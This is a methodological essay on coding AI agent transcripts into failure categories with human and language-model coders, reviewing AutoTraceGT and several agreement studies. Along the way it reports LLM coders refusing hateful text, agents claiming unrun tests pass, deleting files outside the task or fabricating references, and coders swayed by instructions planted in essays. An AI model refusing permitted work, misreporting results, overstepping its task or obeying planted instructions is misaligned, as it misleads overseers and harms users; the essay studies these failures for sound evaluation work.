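### Coders who skip, refuse or obey

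Matching annotators to the groups under attack means giving hateful text to the people it targets. *Locating Risk* (2025) cites studies that found secondary trauma, burnout and post-traumatic stress among people who work with disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds that red-teamers face a distinct risk because they role-play and help create the material.

Ganguli and colleagues warned their reviewers in advance, paid them by the hour, gave them a shared chat channel and let them preview and skip conversations. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging, but the survey was optional, and the average could be low even if one reviewer was badly affected.

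Coders should be free to skip transcripts, but they will probably skip the worst ones. The company should record each skip and offer the transcript to another willing coder, so that it doesn't drop out of the count.

Language models could do some of this reading for people, but they sometimes refuse. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025), a model often declined a simple request to clean up and explain hateful text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to make hate speech less toxic tended to refuse the more toxic texts. Refused transcripts are therefore not a random sample. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) detected refusals and removed those cases, which is reasonable in a study of how models edit text but would distort a count of harm. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts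 are harmful, and an LLM coder refuses 40 of those and 10 of the rest, the harm rate among the remaining transcripts is 6.3% instead of 10%. "Coder refused" should be a separate value, and a person should code those transcripts.

An LLM coder may also follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), instructions planted in essays raised a model's marks by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Red-team transcripts are full of text that people wrote to redirect a language model. The company can tell its LLM coder to treat everything in the transcript as material to judge, but it should test whether this works on attacks that people have already coded. If removing the attacker's instructions changes the labels even though the agent's actions are the same, the coder is responding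 to the attack.

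## Can a language model find the categories?

R.K. needs nearly two weeks to read 200 transcripts closely, and the company has 5,000. A language model can read them all in hours, so the company is tempted to let one write the codebook as well. Checking a codebook the model wrote is harder than checking how it applied a finished one, because nobody has a list of the right categories to compare it with.

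### One prompt, clusters or stages

The simplest method puts as many transcripts as possible into one prompt and asks for a list of failures. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tried something similar with interviews, giving Microsoft's chatbot Copilot whole published datasets and asking for every step of a thematic analysis at once. In one dataset, 12 parents and 21 practitioners talked about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. According to the summary in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025), Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents, and made up seven of its eight quotations. It also tended to draw on the first two or three pages of text. In a coding agent's transcript, those pages hold the instruction and the first edits, while a failed test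 command or a deletion may come much later.

Clustering covers a collection more evenly. A model summarises each transcript, and an embedding program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the summaries with similar numbers, and a person or a model names each group. But the groups form around whatever dominates the summaries. Several hundred runs on tax bugs might end up together whatever the agent did wrong, and a deletion mentioned in half a sentence would hardly change its summary's numbers. Lu and colleagues tested how well clusters predict failure, using embeddings of the first half of each transcript. Compared with a codebook written by GPT-5-mini, the clusters did better on customer-service runs, slightly worse on software bugs and much worse on web browsing.

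Staged pipelines divide the work roughly as human coders do. De Paoli reanalysed the parenting interviews this way with GPT-4o, coding one interview at a time, merging duplicate codes and only then asking for themes. The model produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. All 21 quotations De Paoli checked came from the interviews, but the model had dropped words from four of them. In the example De Paoli prints, it joined two statements without marking the omission, which would be a serious fault in evidence for an agent failure.

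The rerun shows that Copilot's failure was not a limit of language models in general. But it took place more than a year after the Copilot test, with a different tool and far more supervision, so we can't tell from it how much the stages helped. Some of the new themes, such as "Emotional Challenges in Parenting", are also so broad that someone could have guessed them from the study's title.

### How AutoTraceGT builds a codebook

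AutoTraceGT, the system that Lu and colleagues built, is a staged pipeline for agent transcripts. Language models fill four roles, which this table illustrates with invented output from the company's runs:

| Role | What it reads | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open coder | One transcript, 50 messages at a time | Codes of two to five words, each with step numbers, a quotation and a memo | "Assert unseen result", steps 3–4, "All tests pass." |
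| Axial coder | The codes from a batch of 30 transcripts | Categories with definitions and members, and the relations between them | "Claims beyond the evidence", often after "blocked checks" |
| Codebook manager | The batch's categories and the current codebook | A revised codebook and a log of every change | Merge "overstated test coverage" into "claims beyond the evidence" |
| Theoretical coder | The finished codebook and the log | A core category and an account of why runs fail | Agents that cannot run a check tend to report the result they expected |

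The open coder passes a short memo from each block of 50 messages to the next so that it can follow a behaviour across blocks. Its prompt sensibly requires it to rewrite any code that someone could have written before reading the log, and bans words such as "hallucination" or "context window" because such words make it easy to repeat familiar diagnoses.

Another rule suits a failure taxonomy less well. The prompt requires codes to name the kind of behaviour, not the action, so "requests directory listing repeatedly" is a bad code and "re-examines same ground without advancing" is a good one. "Deletes backups" would therefore be too descriptive, and the coder might write "clears obstacles by force" instead. Two people could easily agree on whether an agent deleted a folder but disagree about whether it used force. The attached quotation and step numbers make the problem manageable, because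 R.K. can go back to the action and write a plainer code.

The axial coder also records whether each category appears in failed runs, successful runs or both, and lists codes that fit no category as "underdeveloped". For each category from the batch, the manager can then add it to the codebook, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag a problem. It is instructed to merge whenever an existing category is compatible. It can also confirm, extend, add or contradict a relation.

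The log records each decision with a reason, much like R.K.'s memos. Lu and colleagues trace one category, "edit application errors", through ten versions of a codebook for software bugs. The category began with nine examples of edits that a tool rejected or that immediately broke the code. By the tenth version it had 84 examples, and the manager had merged ten proposed categories into it, including edits to the wrong file, duplicated code and speculative edits. Outsiders can see each merge and object to it, and someone repairing the agent might well do so, because an edit to the wrong file and a missing bracket probably need different repairs.

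### When the pipeline stops

AutoTraceGT stops after two consecutive batches in which fewer than 20% of the manager's decisions add a category. Lu and colleagues treat this as saturation, though they acknowledge it isn't identical to what qualitative researchers mean by the word.

The biggest difference is that the rule doesn't measure what happens inside a category, which was what mattered to Glaser and Strauss. New proposals were still being merged into "Edit application errors" in version ten, and each merger counts towards stopping even if it brings in a kind of error nobody had seen before. Lu and colleagues suggest that a better rule would also take into account how many examples each category has and whether the relations between categories have settled.

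The rule can also stop the pipeline while new categories are still appearing. If each batch yields ten proposals and one is new, the rate is 10% and the pipeline stops, even though every 30 transcripts still add a category. In 12 runs on software bugs, most final rates were well below the limit, with a median of 5.6% and a maximum of 16.7%. But when Lu and colleagues lowered the limit to 10%, GPT-4.1-mini needed seven more batches on average, or 210 transcripts.

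The preference for merging affects the size of the codebook more than it affects the stopping point. Lu and colleagues removed this preference in a test on software bugs by giving adding and merging equal weight. The codebook grew from 20 categories to 26, but the average share of additions rose only from 12.5% to 12.9%.

The main problem for the company is that the pipeline reads so few transcripts. With GPT-5-mini, it stopped after three to six batches, or 90 to 180 transcripts. A random sample of that size has a 70–84% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 0.2% of runs, as the company's deletions do. If the failure appeared once, the axial coder might leave it among the underdeveloped codes, so R.K. should read that list as carefully as the codebook.

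Cost is a poor reason to stop so early. A complete codebook from GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91, although Lu and colleagues had to estimate part of that cost. They put human coding at $3.33 per transcript, assuming eight minutes' work at $25 an hour. At the pipeline's highest rate, about one cent per transcript, the company could process all 5,000 for roughly $50. It could therefore switch off the stopping rule. Such rules make sense when every extra interview takes a researcher a day.

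### How much of a human list it recovers

Lu and colleagues judged the codebooks by comparing them with the human-made taxonomy from *AgentDebug* on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), WebShop (shopping on a simulated website) and GAIA. GPT-5 decided whether two categories meant the same thing. Recall is the share of human categories that the codebook covered, and precision is the share of the codebook's categories that matched a human one. In the single pass, GPT-5-mini coded as many transcripts as fit into one prompt.

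| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, AutoTraceGT | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Recall, single pass | 60.0% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Precision, AutoTraceGT | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Precision, single pass | 70.0% | 41.7% | 70.0% |
| Runs whose human explanation the codebook covered, AutoTraceGT | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| Runs whose human explanation the codebook covered, single pass | 60.8% | 46.0% | 78.8% |

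AutoTraceGT recovered more of the human list than the single pass did on every benchmark. The human lists have only 10 to 15 categories, so the gaps in recall amount to two or three categories per benchmark. AutoTraceGT also produced longer codebooks, with 13 to 20 categories compared with 10 to 12 for the single pass, and a longer list has more chances to match. The comparison also does not isolate the value of the stages, because the single pass could read only what fit in one prompt. A fairer test would give both methods the same transcripts and ask for the same number of categories.

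It is unclear how many transcripts the human lists are based on. Lu and colleagues write in their main text that experts coded about 500 per benchmark, but an appendix gives 100 for ALFWorld and 50 each for GAIA and WebShop. They report a total of more than 7,500 transcripts across all six datasets, which fits the larger figure better because the appendix numbers add up to 6,180. A set of 50 would also be too small for the stopping rule to apply, unless the batches were smaller than 30, because the first batch has nothing to merge with. Perhaps the experts read 500 to build each list and annotated fewer in detail. The percentages don't show which figure is right, and some don't match the printed counts. For example, no number of categories out of 15 gives 75.0%. If the smaller figures are right, some human categories may be based on only one or two runs.

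Lu and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgements by having two graduate students label 100 pairs of categories without seeing GPT-5's answers. The students agreed with GPT-5 (kappa 0.66 and 0.76) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.74). Where both students disagreed with GPT-5, they usually found a match that it rejected, so the true recall may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

The same students reviewed all 17 categories that matched nothing on the human lists. They judged all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were failures. One was an ALFWorld agent producing no action when the task required one, whereas the human list covered only invalid and impossible actions. This is good evidence that the pipeline invents few behaviours, but weaker evidence that the categories are useful. The students saw each category with its definition, supporting excerpts and the coder's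 memos, which made it easy to accept, as in *MASIF*.

### Stable results from similar models

Lu and colleagues also ran the pipeline three times on separate sets of transcripts from the same source. They compared the codebooks by embedding them and measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Codebooks from these repeated runs had an average similarity of 0.923. Pairs of codebooks from different datasets or models had a median similarity of 0.791 and a maximum of 0.94.

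The difference is statistically clear, but the measure is too coarse to show whether every category recurs across runs. In the test that gave adding and merging equal weight, the codebook with 26 categories had a similarity of 0.957 to the one with 20, so six extra categories made less difference than an ordinary rerun. If "deletion outside the task" appeared in one codebook and not in the next, the similarity would hardly change. It would be more useful to report how many of the three runs produced each category.

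The four main models and the GPT-5 judge all came from OpenAI, so their agreement could reflect shared training. Lu and colleagues tried one outside model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on the software bugs. It also met the stopping rule, but its codebooks had a median of 11 categories. The number of failure categories found for an agent is therefore likely to depend on which model does the coding.

### Models propose, experts sort

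Several groups split the work between models and people. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search the web and write long reports. Five models from different developers did the open coding, which should make the results less dependent on any one model family's tendencies. For each run, a model wrote an analysis of what went wrong, then matched the failures to a growing list of concepts or added new ones. A program found similar concepts for a model to merge, and the team dropped any that appeared too rarely, which left 51.

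Experts joined at the axial stage. In three rounds, three of them independently labelled 24 or 54 runs, then spent about five hours discussing differences and revising the definitions. This produced 14 categories, grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation. The largest, with 19% of the failures, is "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent invents professional-sounding methods or references.

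Two of these choices would be risky for the company. Dropping rare concepts before a person sees them could lose the deletions. The models also started from example concepts that came partly from MAST, so the taxonomy is not fully inductive, and any resemblance to MAST does not independently confirm either list.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues then coded 36 runs from two agents that they had not used to build the taxonomy. They found no new categories and concluded that the taxonomy had reached saturation. By the rule of three, new kinds of failure could still occur in up to about 8% of such runs. The test is worth copying because it uses new systems, but it needs more runs.

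### People apply the codebook to new data

In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) more rigorously tested their codebook of what teachers ask an AI tool to do. Claude 3 Sonnet first labelled 256 exchanges, each containing a teacher's request, the tool's reply and the teacher's next message. Two researchers checked all of these labels. The model then labelled another 9,352 exchanges, and the researchers reviewed 1,000 of its outputs and merged similar labels into a draft codebook. Finally, a newer model applied the draft to 11,539 more exchanges, with an "Other" option, and the researchers read the exchanges it labelled "Other". After this round, the codebook had 67 codes.

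Three trained people with backgrounds in education then applied the codes to 2,560 new messages. They found recurring requests that no code covered and added five codes: culturally responsive teaching, foreign language skills, classroom management, school or community events, and school district finance. These gaps had remained even though the models had processed about eight times as many exchanges as the people read messages.

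Some of the five may not be due to the models, because the new messages came from a later period, when people may have begun to use the tool differently. In at least one case, the model had produced a suitable label. Liu and colleagues print a request for culturally relevant activities in a lesson on fractions, which the model labelled "creating culturally relevant activities" during the second phase. The finished codebook had no separate code for it, so the distinction must have been lost when the labels were merged. A company that uses a pipeline should therefore check how labels are merged as well as the first labels.

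The agreement figure is less impressive. On 289 messages, the average Jaccard overlap between two coders' sets of codes was 0.52. The coders trained on these same messages over three rounds, so the figure doesn't show how well they agreed after training. Only one person coded each of the other 2,271 messages.

Even so, this design is a stronger test than comparison with a human list. A human list has gaps, as the 17 unmatched categories suggest, and a model that shares those gaps will score well. When people apply a codebook to new data, each message that fits no code shows a gap, even if a human list has the same one. The coders also learn whether they can tell the definitions apart, which comparing two lists cannot show.

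How closely a model's list resembles a human one also depends on wording. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one language-model agent code interviews and other agents review its codes from fixed perspectives. They give three possible codes for a remark that teammates point fingers when somebody finds a bug: "Absence of Psychological Safety", "Finger-Pointing When Bugs Are Found" and "Need for Blame-Free Post-Mortem Process". All three fit, but a human coder would probably have chosen only one.

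In one test with GPT-5, a reviewing agent that stayed close to the speakers' words increased the recovery of human codes from 70.6% to 88.2%. The reviewers could only keep, rename, move, merge or split existing codes, so some of the gain probably came from wording rather than new observations. The threshold for a match was also low. Lin and colleagues set it at 0.7 on a rescaled measure, which corresponds to an ordinary cosine similarity of only 0.4. As they note, a code without a human match may still be a valid reading of the interview.

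### A focus group with four medical students

*AgentRx* and MAST began with people reading transcripts, and a small study suggests what a model might miss if it went first. *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) used a one-hour focus group in which four medical students discussed an AI tool for practising clinical cases. Three other students, who had used the tool themselves, developed 49 codes. GPT-4o worked through the same 48 passages and produced 137. Two of the human coders compared the lists:

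| GPT-4o's codes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a human code | 43 | 31% |
| Reasonable alternative | 36 | 26% |
| Not reasonable: illogical or without support in the text | 58 | 42% |

GPT-4o also missed 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those about clinical skills and about differences between the tool and a real clinic. It did much better on features the students wanted, which they had usually stated outright.

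Part of the high error rate probably comes from prompting GPT-4o for one to three codes per passage. It gave nearly three on average, although the shortest passage had two words. Prompting a model for failures in every transcript would probably also produce bad codes for the company's successful runs. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the judges were comparing its codes with their own. The 58 bad codes don't contradict the 17 valid categories from AutoTraceGT, because that pipeline groups and merges its codes before anyone judges them.

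When the team asked GPT-4o to group similar codes and add quotations, the model sometimes rephrased the source or paired codes with nonsensical examples, so the team evaluated the ungrouped codes. AutoTraceGT reduces this risk by attaching a quotation and step numbers to every code from the start. A simple program could then check each quotation against the transcript.

The automation saved no time on this one transcript. The human analysis took 34 hours of coding, while the team spent 65 hours building a workflow that ran in 80 minutes. The company would spread those 65 hours over 5,000 transcripts.

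### Researchers who refuse

Some qualitative researchers think that no such workflow is acceptable in their field. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter from 419 researchers in 32 countries. Braun and Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, are among its authors. The letter rules out AI in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding. Glessmer (2026) summarises its three grounds: that generative AI cannot make meaning, that qualitative research needs human researchers, and that the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it.

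The first ground is the most disputed. De Paoli replies that nobody can observe understanding directly, even in other people, so researchers should test whether a person and a model together produce an analysis close enough to a human one. De Paoli doesn't claim that the machine-assisted analysis of the parenting interviews was better than the original. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that careful use of the tools already contradicts the claim about meaning, though Goh founded a company that sells AI for qualitative research.

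Testing the output addresses only part of the objection. If the aim is an interpretation that a particular researcher has reached and can defend, a similar list of themes from a machine doesn't achieve it. But this argument is much weaker when the aim is a set of categories that anyone can apply. If R.K. and M.T. can both recognise a "deletion outside the task", it doesn't matter who first thought of the category.

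Other replies reject the choice between using AI for everything and not using it at all. Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, but Greenhalgh doesn't think they justify a complete ban. Greenhalgh would ask who has authority over the interpretation, and distinguishes analysis that AI leads from analysis that people lead. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) warns that rejecting AI entirely could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer) points out that generative AI covers many models, including open ones that researchers can configure themselves.

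Greenhalgh's distinction is useful for failure taxonomies. People decided on every category, merger and deletion in the teachers' study, whereas models make all these decisions in AutoTraceGT, so Lu and colleagues advise treating its categories as hypotheses for people to review. The letter's third ground applies to both studies, because a better codebook doesn't help the workers or the environment. De Paoli's point-by-point reply doesn't address this ground, while Greenhalgh calls for governance measures.

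### What analysts lose by not reading

*Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an account of building an automated research pipeline, notes that reflexive thematic analysis treats the researcher's engagement with the data as the analysis. A reflexive researcher who skips the reading has therefore done no analysis. The company would lose less by skipping it, but the loss would be hard to see from a finished list of categories.

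A team that leaves the categories to a model can miss the chance to find out what it cares about. R.K. found this out when five runs changed the definition of the common failure. A pipeline might also have proposed "unsupported test claim", but among 20 others, and a manager who had read no transcripts would have had little reason to choose it. Someone who receives finished criteria also misses the grading that led people to revise their criteria in Shankar and colleagues' study.

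Readers also lose the ability to notice gaps. The medical students knew what a real clinic was like, so they could tell that GPT-4o had missed the comparison. Someone who saw only its 137 codes couldn't have told that 21 human codes were missing. Gaps are especially likely when the coder and the agent are similar models. If both treat "all tests pass" as a normal way to end a message, the coder may not mark it as a failure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out blind spots shared by all the leading models.

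Nobody at the company can read all 5,000 transcripts, so R.K. should start with 100 random ones. R.K. should write a list of categories before opening the pipeline's, because a plausible suggestion is hard to ignore. The medical education study recommends a similar order, in which people build the first codebook and the model then suggests additions. The company can then run the pipeline on the full collection with the stopping rule off. For each category missing from R.K.'s list, and each underdeveloped code, R.K. reads the quoted steps and the steps around them. Reading five transcripts for each of twenty new categories would take about 17 hours at ten minutes per transcript. M.T., who has seen neither list, can then try the combined codebook on 100 fresh transcripts and write down every failure that doesn't fit.

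## Can a language model apply the codebook as well as trained people?

Most of the company's 5,000 transcripts are still unread, but R.K. and M.T. now have a codebook they can both apply. A language model could apply it to the rest, and people could label some of the same transcripts and compare the answers. Researchers who made such comparisons in 2026 reported results ranging from near-perfect agreement to performance too poor to use. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the models had to code and what the researchers compared them with.

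### Building an LLM coder

An LLM coder is a language model with a prompt that contains the codebook, plus a program that feeds it transcripts and collects its labels. The prompt must make clear that the model's job is to judge the transcript. Dubois and colleagues found that their refusal scanner sometimes continued the task it was supposed to grade, so they advise clearly marking where the transcript begins and ends.

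The model needs the full definitions from R.K.'s codebook, along with the positive and negative examples, since worked examples helped MAST's automated annotator. Any rule that affects the label belongs in the codebook. If R.K. adds a rule about cache folders only to the prompt, the model and the human coders will be using different definitions of a deletion, and comparing their labels will be misleading.

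Models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that the coder explain its decision and cite the relevant passage before giving a label. For the transcript about the invoice module, the company's coder might return this:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claim to the user | Step 7: "The bug is fixed and all tests pass." |
| Last test result before the claim | Step 6: `command not found` |
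| Explanation | No test started, so no result supports the claim. |
| Unsupported test claim | Yes |
| Confidence | 0.95 |

As with AutoTraceGT's codes, a program can check the quotations. The form requires the coder to quote the last test result because a coder that could quote any result might pick an early failure and overlook a later successful run.

Long transcripts are harder to code because models tend to miss details in the middle. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting them or leaving out messages the coder doesn't need. But a split between steps 6 and 7 would separate the agent's claim from the evidence against it. For this code, the company could have a program extract every edit, test command, test result and message to the user, and give the coder only those. A script can contain a deletion, so for the deletion code the model should read the whole transcript, in overlapping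 pieces that each include the user's instruction.

### Checking what the coder missed

R.K. can improve the prompt by running it on ten transcripts, reading the answers, adjusting it, and trying ten more. A prompt adjusted this way will look better on those transcripts than on others, so validation needs new ones. Dubois and colleagues recommend a sample that covers passed and failed runs, uncertain cases and every label. If the coder only reports the failures it finds, the sample must also include transcripts it didn't flag. Ideally, the people who label the sample don't know the coder's answers.

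Suppose the LLM coder flags 1,400 of the 5,000 transcripts for an unsupported test claim. R.K. and M.T. label 100 of these and 100 of the 3,600 unflagged ones, mixed in random order. They confirm 90 of the flagged cases and find 5 that the coder missed. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents 14 transcripts and each unflagged one represents 36, so the coder has caught about 1,260 true cases and missed about 180. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is about 88%. If R.K. and M.T. had read only flagged transcripts, they could not have estimated how many cases the coder missed.

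This check is too weak for deletions. If a sample of 100 unflagged transcripts contains no missed deletions, up to 3% of all unflagged runs, or about 150, could still contain one. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and labelling what it finds, or adding synthetic cases. The company could do both by labelling the 250 transcripts that contain a delete command and using a script to plant some deletions in other transcripts.

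Dubois and colleagues tested their scanner on 400 samples, and it chose the correct one of four refusal labels 99.0% of the time. One researcher supplied the correct labels, which is reasonable for something as visible as a refusal. While reviewing the results, the team noticed agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, so it widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include them and reran the scanner on the validation set. The new definition is better, but the second run was no longer an independent test. The company should keep a batch of human-labelled transcripts that nobody looks at until the prompt is final.

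Changing the model also calls for new validation, because two models can apply the same prompt differently. R.K. can reuse the human labels for this, as long as nobody has used them to tune the prompt.

### People and models before a blind expert

Validation normally treats the people's labels as correct. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues tested that assumption in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), using the 72-code codebook from the teachers' study. Five models coded the same 2,560 messages that the three trained people had coded in that study. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.30 between a person and a model, compared with 0.52 between two people. Researchers would usually take this gap as a sign that the models coded worse.

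The researchers then asked an education researcher with teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding, to compare 855 pairs of code sets. Each pair was for the same message and in random order, and the expert did not know who or what had produced the codes. Of these pairs, 555 compared a person's codes with a model's. The expert chose a winner in 515 of them, preferring the person's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times. If the expert had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time (p = 0.537).

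Two coders can apply a codebook equally well and still have low overlap. If a teacher asks for a lesson on fractions for pupils who are learning English, one coder might choose "Entire Lesson Planning" and another "English Language Learners". Both codes fit, but the overlap is zero.

The even split is an average over five quite different models:

| Model | Overlap with people | How often the expert preferred it to a person | 95% interval |
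|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% | 49–69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% | 48–68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 39–59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% | 30–50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% | 28–47% |

The expert preferred the top three models in 171 of 310 decided pairs (55%) and the other two in 79 of 205 (39%). The overall result could have favoured either side, depending on which models the study included.

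Liu and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each coder so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the expert would prefer one coder to the other. Claude Opus scored 0.351, the best person 0.288 and GPT-4o −0.524. By these scores, the expert would prefer Claude Opus to the best person about 52% of the time and to GPT-4o about 71% of the time. GPT-4o did poorly partly because it left 40.7% of messages without any code, compared with 2.2% for people.

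These results depend on one expert's preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders, and nobody can measure how reproducible the preferences are without a second expert. The expert may also have preferred larger sets of codes, since people assigned 1.52 codes per message and the three strongest models assigned between 1.64 and 2.10. The study also used only one codebook, so the 51.5% figure may not apply to agent transcripts, though the warning about overlap probably does.

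### Codes that needed people

The expert's choices also show which codes each side handled better. The table covers disputed cases, in which only one of the two sets contained the code:

| Code | Expert agreed when a person applied it | Expert agreed when a model applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered scaffolding (support at several levels) | 86% | 27% |
| Summative assessments (tests of what pupils have learned) | 75% | 21% |
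| Multimedia use in teaching | 71% | 35% |
| Special education plans | 64% | 64% |
| English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |

People did better when the teacher implied a purpose without stating it. Models did better on some codes that, in the expert's view, people had applied too narrowly. For the English language arts skills code, the human coders' overlap with one another was 0.48, close to their average, so an agreement check would not have revealed a problem. The coders tended to leave the code out of the same messages.

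Liu and colleagues sorted 49 of the codes into four groups. They would let a model apply 6 with little or no review, and have people check the uncertain cases for another 16. They preferred the models' coding for 12 and found that 15 needed people. Deciding code by code is sensible, but the individual decisions are uncertain because the median code had only 18 disputed pairs. For example, "Unit planning" is in the first group although only three of its disputed cases came from people.

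A model's stated confidence can help people find the uncertain cases. When Claude Opus gave a confidence of at least 0.9, its code matched the human code 83% of the time, compared with 17% in its lowest confidence band. GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a rule that sends everything below 0.9 to a person would send all of its work. The company would need a separate threshold for each model.

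### Three more studies, three verdicts

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a benchmark for coding text with language models. In its first test, 59 low-cost models sorted 1,000 short posts about academic research into sincere praise, serious criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. The ten best models matched the reference labels on 97.2% to 99.8% of posts. Coding 50,000 posts with any of these ten would cost about $1 to $5.

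Models supplied those reference labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post entered the benchmark only if both of them and Claude Opus 4.1 gave it the same label. Haman then checked all 1,000 labels. Requiring the models to agree removes borderline posts on which people would probably disagree too. The result therefore shows that cheap models can reproduce the judgements of expensive ones in clear cases, but not that they match a trained team. The posts were still hard for some models. Half were sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread, and Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised only 4% of these.

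In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the much harder job of checking 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures for 121 features, such as dancing or psychological discomfort. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect coder. The best model averaged 0.41 on 115 of the features, nearly all of which a single expert had coded. On the other six, which concern people moving or singing in unison, the best score was 0.54. Two human coders' agreement on those six had a kappa of 0.57.

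The models did fairly well on ceremonies, dancing and singing, which authors usually mention outright, and poorly on features that a reader has to infer. Longer texts produced more false alarms. The prompt defined each feature but gave no worked examples, and it told the models to return only a number. Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a proper codebook might narrow the gap.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They took 14 yes-or-no coding tasks from published political science, such as whether a text concerns taxes, and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models and the three authors, who are doctoral students, coded the texts from the same instructions. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 among people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people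 and each model except the oldest. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models.

Labels from people whose alpha is 0.28 are too unreliable to be of much use, and so are labels from a model that only matches those people. The authors deliberately skipped training and discussion so that people and models would have the same information, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Their stronger evidence is that models tended to have trouble with the same texts as people. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, models matched a given person on 89% of texts when the other two people agreed with each other, but on only 66% when those two disagreed.

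Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the rules for one task, which raised alpha among people from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models then agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. So a revision that helps R.K. and M.T. could make the company's LLM coder worse.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | What coders had to do | What the models had to match | Result |
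|---|---|---|---|
| Haman | Choose one of five categories for a short post | Labels on which three strong models agreed | Best models: 97–99.8% agreement |
| Goodall and colleagues | Find 121 features in texts with a median length of 653 words | Mostly one expert's labels | Best average F1: 0.41 on the main set |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Answer one yes-or-no question per text | Three people without joint training | Most models agreed with people about as well as people did with each other |
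| Liu and colleagues | Choose any of 72 codes for a message | Three trained people, then a blind expert | Low overlap, but no overall preference for people |

Whether a model's label counts as an error can depend on the standard of comparison. Suppose a model marks "psychological discomfort" in a description of an initiation and the expert coder does not. Goodall and colleagues would count this as a false alarm. In Liu and colleagues' design, a blind judge might decide that the model was right. Haman's procedure would probably have removed the text before anyone tested a model on it.

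The difficulty of the task and the choice of model also matter. Goodall and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, including two with only 3 and 4 billion parameters, while Liu and colleagues included stronger ones from 2026. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference contributes. A good next experiment would give the ritual texts to a current model with a full codebook, and have blinded experts judge every label on which the model and the original coder differ.

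Like the easier tasks, "unsupported test claim" is a yes-or-no question with a detailed definition. But the transcripts are much longer than any of these texts, so two studies of agents are a closer comparison.

### What the coder can see of an agent's work

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of coding agents that add different features to the same program. They had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by ten symptoms, such as the "broken commitment", in which an agent says it finished a change that the merged code doesn't contain. GPT-5 could name a coordination failure only if the agents' messages contained explicit evidence of it. Human experts independently labelled 50 random runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48 of them (96%, 95% interval 86% to 99%).

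Khatua and colleagues give no figure corrected for chance, but the correction would probably make little difference. Even if two coders would agree on 65% of runs by luck, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.65)/0.35, or about 0.89. The small sample is a bigger weakness, as it is for MAST's kappa. Fifty runs average only five per symptom, which is too few to test the rarer symptoms. The researchers coded the underlying causes by hand in a separate set of 50 runs, because they thought a model couldn't reliably interpret runs deeply enough to identify causes.

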